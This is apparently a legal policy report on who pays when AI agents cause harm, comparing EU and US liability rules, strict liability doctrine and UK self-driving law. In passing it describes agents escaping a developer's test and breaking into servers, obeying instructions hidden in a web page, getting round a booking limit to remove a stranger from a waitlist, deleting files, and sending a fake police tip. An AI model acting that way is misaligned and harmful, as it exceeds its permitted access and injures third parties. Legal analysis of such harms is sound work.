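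The cousin would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the law would help a good deal. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in a form people can understand. This changes more in Europe than it would in America, where parties already have broad rights to each other's documents. Judges must take trade secrets into account, but they can order measures to keep them confidential.

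The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use

In technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can also have the court presume it. Under the recitals, claimants don't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

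A developer's best remaining defence is the "development risk" defence, which requires proof that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Its success again depends on how generally the court describes the risk. Researchers know that agents sometimes delete things they shouldn't, but perhaps no one knew that this agent would misread this kind of folder. The recital about unexpected behaviour supports the general description, but a recital cannot remove a defence that the articles expressly grant, so the EU's Court of Justice will probably have to reconcile the two.

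A third party's involvement doesn't reduce the developer's liability. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and a defective agent obeys them, the developer still owes the victim full compensation. The developer also can't limit that liability by contract.

### National laws four days before the deadline

Each of the 27 member states has to write the directive into national law before victims can sue under its rules, and many are late. In June, the law firm Faegre Drinker reported in *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) that only Hungary had finished and 13 states had made no significant progress. By August, Croatia and Lithuania had also adopted laws, according to an updated survey by the law firm Covington (2025). Germany's parliament voted on its act on 8 October, as Hausding had announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).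 The act appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, a blog post by Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian business owner. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

If a state misses the deadline, the cousin generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. But the judge would have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive, as far as that law's wording allows.

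The national laws will also differ. Finland doesn't intend to allow the development risk defence at all, while Germany is keeping it for most products, including software. Swedish and Finnish drafters dropped the word "excessive" from the presumption for complex cases, which Faegre Drinker thinks may make the presumption easier to use. A victim in Helsinki may therefore win a case about an agent's unforeseeable behaviour that a victim in Berlin would lose.

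### The directive that Europe withdrew

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims against a business that used an AI system carelessly. Both companies and individuals could have relied on it, for any loss that national law recognised.

Its main innovation was a presumption about causation. If a claimant proved that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, that the AI system's output caused the damage, and that the breach had probably influenced the output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output, subject to rebuttal. For AI systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where this link was excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. The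 proposal would not have created strict liability, so it would not have helped people harmed by a careful developer's system, but it would have suited a company in Hugging Face's position much better than the product directive does.

In an article for the policy institute CEPA, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, calls the withdrawal a mistake. He says victims lack the logs and documentation they need, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to the small firms that adapt their models. The product directive protects the injured person from such contracts, but largely leaves companies free to divide the cost among themselves.

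*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the governing majority split when Parliament debated the subject in October 2026. Socialists and Greens want new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act doesn't provide compensation, so that is a reasonable answer to a complaint about too few safety rules but not to one about liability.

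### Two American proposals

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is instead a model bill for state legislatures. It covers only powerful general-purpose models and works through each state's existing product law.

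| | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Human beings | Individuals and attorneys general | Depends on state law |
| Purely financial loss | Not covered | Covered | Depends on state law |
| Unexpected behaviour | Manufacturer should remain liable | Part of the "design" | No defence |
| Must the claimant prove a safer design? | No | Usually | Depends on state law |

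The AI LEAD Act's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". This would end the argument that nobody designed what the model learned, except perhaps for rare failures. The same clause describes the "usual result" of development, so a developer could argue that a failure in one task out of 100,000 is not usual. A claimant would not have to show an alternative design if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable", but, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out, the bill doesn't define that phrase.

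The bill covers financial injury, so it would help the stranger at the gym more than anything in current law if the lost place was worth money. It might help Hugging Face less, because its findings mention harm to businesses but its list of who may sue includes only individuals and attorneys general. According to the sponsors' summary, Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would leave stronger state protections in place and apply to lawsuits over harm that occurred before it was enacted.

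The Future of Life Institute's bill is better on evidence and safeguards. It would go well beyond California's AB 316 by barring a developer from arguing that its model "acted autonomously, acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". Courts would have to consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, for example by approving each action, and whether the developer tested it properly before release. Developers would have to keep logs and test results for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

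### When somebody has changed the model

Someone other than the original developer has often altered an agent before it causes harm. Under the EU directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer itself. A company that downloads a model, trains it further and sells it as a hospital scheduler would probably qualify. Further training through the original developer's paid service seems different, because modifications the developer authorises stay within its control. Andrew didn't modify anything by typing instructions, and he wasn't running a business, so this rule wouldn't make him a manufacturer.

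Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part they didn't touch. This defence works for a refurbished car with faulty original brakes, but it works badly for a neural network, because a little extra training can change behaviour in unrelated areas. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

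The American proposals differ on when modifying an AI system shifts responsibility away from its developer. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's substantial modification if the developer neither authorised the modification nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, routine fine-tuning never shifts responsibility, and neither does any change that the developer should have known its release would enable. The developer also has the burden of proof. A company that publishes a model's weights knows that people will remove the safeguards, so it would remain liable for much of what they do. This gives developers a strong reason to test how easily the safeguards can be removed, but it could also stop some from publishing weights.

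### Harm before any sale

Suppose the agent deletes the cousin's photographs a week before its release, after escaping from the developer's own test and breaking into the server where the family keeps its files. The model and the damage are the same as before, but the developer has not yet sold anything.

In the United States, a product liability claim over an AI system that escapes during testing would probably fail. California's supreme court founded modern strict product liability in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), on the basis that the manufacturer had placed the article on the market. Courts have since extended it to leased goods and free samples, but those still reach people outside the company through commerce, while an escaped test system reaches them only by accident. This result is odd because the developer has more control over its agent during a test than at any later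 time, and no customer shares the blame.

Neither American proposal clearly closes the gap. The AI LEAD Act covers developers that build systems for their own use, and its definition of design includes testing. But its test for defects applies "at the time of sale or distribution", and an unreleased system has been neither sold nor distributed. A claimant could try to allege careless testing rather than a defect, which is close to an ordinary negligence claim. The Future of Life Institute's bill does not itself require a sale, and it covers companies that operate a model for themselves. However, it depends on state product law, and a state court could still require a sale.

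The EU's new product liability directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. The company can become liable once it puts the product into service, meaning its first commercial use in the Union. In *Veedfald* (2001), a case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a Danish county authority could be liable for a defective fluid used to prepare a kidney for transplant. One of the authority's hospitals had made the fluid and another had used it, without any sale.

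A developer would answer that testing comes before use, and that a carmaker doesn't put a car into service by crash-testing it. This seems right for a short laboratory test, but it is less convincing when a company runs tens of thousands of agents for days on systems with a route to the internet. The recitals also excuse a manufacturer if another person made the product leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will, but this doesn't cover an agent that gets out on its own, because the agent is not another person. The location of the test is a bigger obstacle, because a test on servers in California is not a first use in the Union, even if the photographs were in Lyon.

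*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate in Europe over who should be responsible for harm during testing, and the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. For now, the cousin would have to prove that the developer ran its test carelessly, or persuade a court that such tests are dangerous enough to justify strict liability even without a defect.

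## Does strict liability for dangerous activities or animals fit AI?

In the 1860s John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal disused mine shafts under it, and when the reservoir filled, water burst through them and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, since he had chosen competent contractors and knew nothing about the shafts. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made him pay anyway. The judges approved a rule that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes must keep it in at his own risk. Lord Cairns added that the use of the land had to be "non-natural", which later judges took to mean out of the ordinary.

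An AI laboratory's sandbox resembles that reservoir, because OpenAI kept something dangerous there for its own purposes and it escaped into another company's property. But the English rule is narrower than the American version. It would give little help to a company like Hugging Face, because the House of Lords confirmed in *Transco v. Stockport* (2003) that it protects only rights in land. The stranger at the gym could not use it at all, because Australia's High Court absorbed the rule into ordinary negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v. General Jones* (1994).

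### The American tests

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of case law called Restatements. Courts often follow them, although they don't have to. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- whether it carries a high degree of risk to people, land or movable property
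- whether the resulting harm is likely to be great
- whether the risk remains even with reasonable care
- how uncommon the activity is
- whether it is inappropriate to its location
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A judge weighs these factors together. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010) replaces the list with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Location and social value are no longer separate factors. Blasting with dynamite qualifies under either test, but driving, however dangerous, fails under section 20 because it is common.

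Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The farmer's strict liability claim failed because frightening mink is not one of the risks that make blasting abnormally dangerous, as flying rock is. Likewise, if a court classed training frontier models as abnormally dangerous because a model might help someone release a pathogen, a company could not simply rely on that ruling to recover damages after an AI agent emptied its database.

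### Care and quantity

After a car accident, a court hearing a negligence claim asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the court doesn't ask whether the driver needed such a large car, or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Economists distinguish how carefully people do an activity from how much of it they do. Negligence law makes people careful. Strict liability also makes them pay for the harm they cause despite being careful, which gives them a reason to do less of the activity.

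Suppose a developer tests hacking agents in rounds and takes every precaution that negligence law requires. Each round still causes outsiders $30,000 of harm on average, and the developer learns less from each round than from the one before.

| Round | Value to the developer | Worth running under negligence? | Worth running under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | $60,000 | Yes | Yes |
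| 3 | $40,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | $20,000 | Yes | No |
| 5 | $5,000 | Yes | No |

A careful developer is not liable under negligence law, so it runs all five rounds. They are worth $225,000 and cause $150,000 of harm, for a net gain of $75,000. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for the harm even if it was careful, so it stops after three rounds. Those are worth $200,000 and cause $90,000 of harm, for a net gain of $110,000.

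Now suppose the fourth round reveals flaws in common software, and that this knowledge is worth $25,000 to other companies. The round is then worth $45,000 in total and causes $30,000 of harm, so it should be run. Under strict liability, the developer still won't run it, because it would receive only $20,000 of the value and pay for all of the harm.

This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for AI. Weil answers that the government should subsidise whatever benefits the public, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from suppressing particular behaviour. If a company had to pay whenever someone misused its model's advice on medicine doses, it would still train the model to say less than it should, however large its grant. Only a subsidy for that specific kind of answer would help, and no legislature is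 likely to design one. The objection is strong for information, which helps many people who pay little for it, but weaker for an agent that enters strangers' servers. Hardly anyone benefits from that behaviour, though preventing it completely might mean limiting useful agents too.

### When courts refuse

The leading American decision against strict liability is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990), which Judge Richard Posner wrote for a federal appeals court. In January 1979 Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, into a railway tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked in a railway yard near Chicago, families had to leave their homes, and the railway company spent about $981,000 on the cleanup, according to the trial court's *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987). The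 trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable.

Posner's court reversed that ruling. Acrylonitrile does not eat through steel, so the leak must have come from somebody's careless handling or maintenance of the car. If ordinary care can prevent an accident, the threat of a negligence claim is enough to encourage it, and a court need not discourage the activity itself. Posner also doubted that the activity could change much, because the railway network runs through big cities and a detour might be longer and no safer.

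The railway company had stressed how dangerous the chemical was, but Posner thought the relevant question was how dangerous it is to ship, not to touch or breathe. Nearly every proposal to treat AI as abnormally dangerous faces the same difficulty, because a claimant must first identify the dangerous activity.

### Training, deployment and open weights

Three activities might qualify as dangerous enough for strict liability: training a frontier model (including the developer's tests during training), deploying an agent, and releasing a model's weights for anyone to download. The six factors give a different result for each.

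| Factor | Training and testing | Deploying an agent | Releasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk to people or property | Disputed | Low for most tasks | Depends on what others do |
| Great harm likely | Yes, if a dangerous model escapes | Usually not | Yes, for a dangerous model |
| Risk remains despite care | Disputed | Often not, if a person approves each step | Yes, because nobody can recall the copies |
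| Uncommon | Yes, for now | No | Fairly |
| Wrong location | Only if the machines can reach the internet | At a power station, perhaps | Copies have no one location |
| Danger outweighs value | Disputed | Rarely | Disputed |

Deployment is the weakest candidate for strict liability as an abnormally dangerous activity. Companies use agents for routine office work, and private individuals such as Andrew use them to book gym classes. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, that common use is enough to rule it out.

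Training looks like a better fit, and it is the activity Weil mainly wants on the list. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) considers frontier models that could plausibly cause over $500 million of damage. Very few organisations train such models, so he thinks training them is clearly not in common usage. He also finds it hard to deny that building something so powerful without anyone knowing how to make it safe creates a highly significant risk of physical harm. Renee Henson's law review article, *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, likewise relies on developers' admissions that they don't know what their technology can do.

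#### How large is the risk?

The evidence that AI poses great physical danger still consists mostly of forecasts. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the Hugging Face attack injured nobody and that the fake tip an Anthropic agent sent to the police was flagged as spam. Porcaro, who wants courts to treat advanced AI as they treat dynamite, concedes that judges have traditionally looked for injuries and property damage, not stolen data. He thinks they might extend the rule to cyberattacks with physical effects, such as a power cut.

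However, some of the forecasts come from the likely defendants. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes executives on human extinction, biological attacks and a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A company that publishes such warnings will find it harder to argue in court that the risk is insignificant.

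#### Could care remove it?

The same groups allege that "there is no reliable method to control" the companies' systems. They did not bring a strict liability claim, but proving this allegation would establish the most important condition for one. The California Attorney General, however, blames the Hugging Face attack on missing safeguards and poor monitoring. Those allegations suit a negligence claim, but they help a developer defeat strict liability, because OpenAI could quote the state's complaint and argue, as Cyanamid did, that care would have prevented the accident.

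Porcaro calls the attack a perfect example of an abnormally dangerous activity because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards. But if the test was dangerous because it had few safeguards, the attack is a much better example of carelessness. An example that supports strict liability would have to show agents escaping even from a well-run test.

The tests concern the risk that remains after reasonable care, even if a more extreme precaution would remove it. A construction company could dig a tunnel by hand, but blasting remains abnormally dangerous because reasonable care doesn't require giving up dynamite. A developer could run its tests on machines with no outside connection. If that is practical, as it may be for a short test of hacking skill, the risk is avoidable and negligence law can deal with it. A deployed agent has to reach websites and email to be useful, so more of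 its danger survives reasonable care. But deployed agents are in common use, which weighs against strict liability.

#### What counts as common?

Few companies train frontier models today, but Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread as more developers become capable of producing them. Training could then become common just as it becomes more dangerous. The *Restatement (Third)*'s commentary treats supplying electricity as common even where a single company runs the wires, because the wires reach most buildings. Developers can already argue that their activity is common too, because their models reach most offices. The comparison seems weak for training, which affects the neighbours only when something escapes, but strong for the services that developers sell.

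#### Guns and released weights

Releasing a model's weights leaves considerable risk even with reasonable care, but Ramakrishnan identifies another obstacle to strict liability for dangerous activities. Courts have generally refused to impose it on people who sell dangerous things. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, Oregon's supreme court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity, whereas a gun causes harm when someone misuses it.

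That reasoning protects a developer when a criminal downloads its model and uses it to attack a hospital. It is weaker when a customer downloads the model for ordinary work and the agent attacks a hospital unasked, because nobody misused the agent and the danger was already in the model's weights. Gun law is therefore a better guide to harm from misuse than to harm from an AI system's own conduct.

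Strict liability could apply only to a model's dangerous abilities, instead of to the whole model. It would cover designing a new pathogen but not sending email efficiently. Ramakrishnan doubts that judges could decide which abilities qualify. Carrying out a long cyberattack without help seems dangerous enough, but an agent that can do that can also find flaws in complicated code, and perhaps in simple code. These abilities differ in how much risk they add and how much good they do, and a court that weighed the risks against the benefits would in effect be applying a negligence test. Releasing a model that finds software flaws may even make people safer on balance, if defenders use it more than attackers do.

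### Can a release be negligent in itself?

Weil argues that strict liability would fill a gap in negligence law. If a developer runs all the standard tests and its agent harms someone through behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, he says, a court could not fault the developer for omitting a precaution. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil concludes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" in such cases.

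Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a court can find the release itself careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket where they cannot do so without substantial risk to others. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions. A jury might well punish a company that admitted releasing a product it could not make safe.

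Ramakrishnan is right that Weil overstates the gap. But the drug in *Lance* was allegedly too dangerous for anyone to use, whereas most AI agents will be worth releasing even though they sometimes hurt people. Someone injured by such an agent would still lose under negligence, because the release was reasonable, while Weil's proposal would make the developer pay. Their real disagreement is about who should pay when worthwhile risks cause harm. Weil's position is fairer to the victim, but Ramakrishnan's avoids imposing liability costs on good products whose benefits go largely to other people.

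### The ARCH Act

A legislature can put an activity on the list without waiting for a judge to weigh the factors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for American states. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous, and makes developers strictly liable for "catastrophic harm". To qualify, a model must cause at least one of the following:

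- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something equally vital to the state
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths, injuries and damage can add up over twelve months. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. As in the institute's product liability bill, it would be no defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of them, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves. Businesses that deploy the model, ordinary users and universities would owe nothing under this bill, though other laws would still apply to them.

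The bill bases strict liability on the size of the harm, regardless of what any human intended. The developer is strictly liable if a terrorist uses its model to make a pathogen that kills 100 people, and also if an agent cuts off a hospital's power unasked and 100 patients die. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives the example of a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon, which is misuse harm. If the hospital power cut kills only 99 patients and does not count as disrupting critical infrastructure, their families have no claim under the bill. They would presumably gain a claim if one of the developer's models killed a 100th person in an unrelated accident within the year.

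These thresholds address some of Ramakrishnan's worries. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to rob a digital wallet, and he thinks it absurd to make the developer pay. The ARCH Act would not make the developer pay in that case, but it also excludes the gym case and the Hugging Face attack, along with most of the incidents that made people interested in strict liability.

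According to the institute's summary, frontier development is ultrahazardous "only when" a model causes catastrophic harm. That reverses the traditional logic, in which blasting is abnormally dangerous even when nothing goes wrong. A company that blasts carefully but breaks one window still has to pay for it. The comparison with blasting therefore doesn't support a much higher threshold for AI, though a legislature may choose one, perhaps to protect innovation.

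The bill also applies mainly to losses so large that the developer may be unable to pay them. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars choosing between two ways to release a model. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, the company goes bankrupt either way, so it has no financial reason to prefer the safer release. Under negligence, extra precautions might still persuade a jury to let the company survive. This is a serious weakness in a bill confined to catastrophes. Lawmakers faced a similar problem with nuclear power.

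The bill would make developers that release weights liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes from any use of the model, or of models derived from it, within five years. The time limit gives developers some certainty, but the drafting could cause two problems. The clause covers "high-capability" models, a term the bill never defines. The bill's general clause also makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm, foreseeable or not and with no five-year limit, so a court would have to decide which clause governs a downloaded model. According to the summary of Kahn's article, strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for the harm its customers cause with a model may prefer to control the work itself.

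### The European Parliament study

Strict liability could depend on an AI system's use instead of its size. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study the European Parliament published in July 2025, proposes it for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, including those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control critical infrastructure. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the provider, the deployer or both would pay, depending on how involved each was. They could not escape liability by showing that they were diligent or that the system acted autonomously. They could rely on force majeure, an extraordinary event outside their control, and perhaps on the victim's own recklessness.

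The proposal covers "physical or virtual harm". It doesn't list which losses are recoverable or cap compensation, and it drops the development risk defence that the product liability directive keeps. The victim could claim from the company that ran the system, and that company could then pursue the manufacturer. This is sensible for a third party who doesn't know which of several companies caused the harm. But the European Commission has not proposed a law based on the study.

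The table applies these approaches to four harms. The common-law column assumes that an American court has already accepted frontier development as abnormally dangerous.

| Harm | Common law | ARCH Act | European Parliament study |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent takes a stranger's place on a gym waiting list | No, because the harm is not physical | No, too small | No, not a high-risk use |
| Agents escape a test and enter a company's servers | Doubtful without physical damage | No, unless the damage is enormous | Probably not, since the test is not a high-risk use |
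| A hospital's agent wrongly delays one patient, who dies | Doubtful, because this is not the danger that put the activity on the list | No, unless it forms part of a much larger toll | Perhaps, since the AI Act lists systems for emergency triage |
| A terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen that kills 200 people | Doubtful, because a human misused the model | Yes | Probably not |

None of them gives a clear remedy for small harms by general-purpose agents, which have been the usual kind so far.

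### Tigers and dogs

Animals are a more natural comparison for AI than dynamite, because they too act without being told to. Anyone who keeps a wild animal, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes, however carefully it was confined. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if he knows, or has reason to know, that the animal has a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind, and that tendency causes the harm. Lawyers sometimes call this the "one-bite rule", because after a dog's first bite its owner has reason to know it is dangerous.

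Strict liability for wild animals depends on the species, however tame the individual animal is. In *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog upset a circus elephant, Bullu, which chased it and knocked over a booth with a woman inside. The English judge accepted that Bullu was as tame as a cow, but the circus still had to pay because elephants are a dangerous species. If frontier agents counted as wild, a developer could not avoid liability by showing that its model had passed every safety test.

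It is harder to say whether AI agents count as wild animals. A wild species is one that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove thinks AI closely resembles such animals, and in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* (2026) he complains that the law regulates tigers much more heavily than AI. But most agents complete most of their tasks without hurting anyone, and people keep them for use, as farmers keep dogs and horses. The rule for domestic animals therefore seems to fit today's agents better, though a model that developers train for hacking and test without its usual filters is closer to a tiger.

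The rule for domestic animals works badly when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an agent interferes with strangers' records once in every 100,000 tasks. A user who gives it ten tasks a day has less than a 4% chance of seeing this in a year, so almost no user would know about the tendency. A developer handling ten million tasks a day could find about 100 examples daily if it looked. If liability depends on knowledge, it should usually fall on the developer.

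The one-bite rule would be stricter for AI than for dogs. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so one copy's misconduct is evidence about all of them, whereas one dog's bite proves nothing about another dog. The developer would therefore get one free bite for the whole model, not one for each customer, at least where the copies work in similar software. The developer may claim another for each new version, but a court should be slow to accept this if the developer trained that version in much the same way and never checked whether the problem was gone.

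When an agent does something that no model has done before, the domestic-animal rule gives the victim no claim, and only the wild-animal rule would help. Whether misbehaviour counts as new can depend on how the known tendency is described. Andrew had reportedly seen his agent get round a booking limit before it removed the stranger. The removal is covered if the known tendency is "exploits flaws in booking systems", but not if it is "books too far ahead". Foreseeability in negligence turns on the same question of description.

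Both rules also place liability on the animal's keeper, so a breeder who sells a tiger to a zoo doesn't pay when the tiger mauls a visitor years later. For a model that people download, the keeper would seem to be the user, who may understand it least. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, there is a good case that the developer is the keeper, because it can watch the model, change it or switch it off. But in the gym case, Anthropic, the OpenClaw project and Andrew each had some control over the agent.

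Some legislatures have abandoned the one-bite rule. In California, a dog's owner is liable for the first bite even if the dog has always been gentle. A similar statute for AI agents would deal with both rare and new misbehaviour, but it would have to cover more than physical injury to help the stranger at the gym, and its drafters would have to decide which of these three parties counts as the owner.

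## How did self-driving vehicle law move responsibility away from the user?

Legislators have already written rules for self-driving cars, which act without being told to. When a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the person inside didn't choose to run the light and the manufacturer didn't want it to happen, so this is autonomous-conduct harm, like the stranger's removal from the gym's waiting list. Britain has the most complete scheme. It excuses the person in the driving seat, but only if the government has approved the car and a named company is responsible for how it drives.

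### A law written for drivers

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Three of its levels matter most for liability:

- **Level 2.** The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla's Autopilot works this way.
- **Level 3.** The car drives itself in some conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person in the driving seat may look away but must take over when the car asks.
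- **Level 4.** The car needs no human help within a defined area, so it can carry only passengers, or nobody at all. Robotaxis work this way.

Traffic law assumes that somebody is driving. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968), an international treaty, required every moving vehicle to have a driver, and most driving offences concern what that person did. At level 3, control can pass between the person and the system during a journey, so a court may have to establish which of them was driving just before a crash. At level 4 there is no driver, so the police have nobody to fine and an injured cyclist has no careless motorist to sue. The cyclist could try to prove a defect in the software, but most people hurt in ordinary crashes deal with the driver's insurer and don't have to go to court.

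### Britain's insurer pays first

The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is meant to keep that simplicity. Suppose Maya is cycling to work when a car driving itself turns across her path and breaks her leg.

1. Maya claims from the car's insurer. She has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, and what she lost. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective.
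2. The insurer pays her. It can pay less if she was partly to blame, for example because she was riding without lights.
3. The insurer looks for somebody to reimburse it. Anyone who would have been liable to Maya, such as the manufacturer or another motorist, is liable to the insurer instead.

The person in the car can also claim for injuries, unless the accident happened entirely because they carelessly let the car start driving itself when it shouldn't have. An insurer may refuse to cover a policyholder who tampered with the software or ignored a safety-critical update, but it must still pay Maya.

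At the third step, the insurer has to prove fault or a defect, which is as hard as it would have been for Maya, but the insurer has more reason to try. Suppose the same software error injures 40 people, each of whom loses £50,000, and proving the error would cost £500,000 in expert evidence. No victim would spend £500,000 to recover £50,000. An insurer that covers all 40 cars has paid out £2 million, so the case is worth bringing.

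### A company that answers for the driving

The insurance rule gets Maya paid, but it doesn't give anyone the power to make the manufacturer fix the car. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds that power. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in stated places and circumstances. A vehicle travels autonomously if no individual is controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately.

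Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure the vehicle keeps meeting this test. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and must be named on a public register before the vehicle can use its self-driving feature. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that a licensed operator must also oversee any journey on which nobody in the car is expected to take over. One company may hold both roles.

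Regulators can act against the responsible company whenever its vehicle commits a "traffic infraction", meaning anything that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. They don't have to show that the company was careless. They can order it to prevent a repetition, fine it, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. They can also order it to compensate road users for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance". That category is so wide that, if a similar rule covered websites, a regulator could order compensation for the stranger at the gym, who was inconvenienced by losing a place in the queue. Maya couldn't insist on such an order, because the regulator would decide whether to make one.

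Treating the car as if a person were driving it raises the question of what that imaginary driver was thinking, which California's SB 53 leaves open. British law requires officials to assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. This works well on the road because speeding and careless driving are offences whatever the driver was thinking.

The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be convicted of an offence arising from the way the car drives itself. The immunity has limits:

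- It ends if the car has asked the user to take over and the time allowed has run out, although the car must still deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.
- It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the user has chosen to walk away from.
- It doesn't apply if the user knows that somebody has tampered with the car to make it drive itself somewhere it isn't authorised to.
- It covers only the manner of driving, so a drunk user can still be guilty of an offence.

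The act also punishes companies that hide safety information from the government. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. By comparison, SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### How well must the car drive?

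Parliament set the minimum standard at the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the detailed principles, explains that the department prefers this standard to the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier consultation wanted a higher standard. The department replied that nobody had defined one, and that waiting for safer cars could lead to deaths that cars meeting the minimum standard would prevent.

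The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer crashes than human drivers, because British trials are too small to produce reliable statistics. Its draft instead lists ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and staying within the car's design limits. An examiner can test a car against these before it goes on sale.

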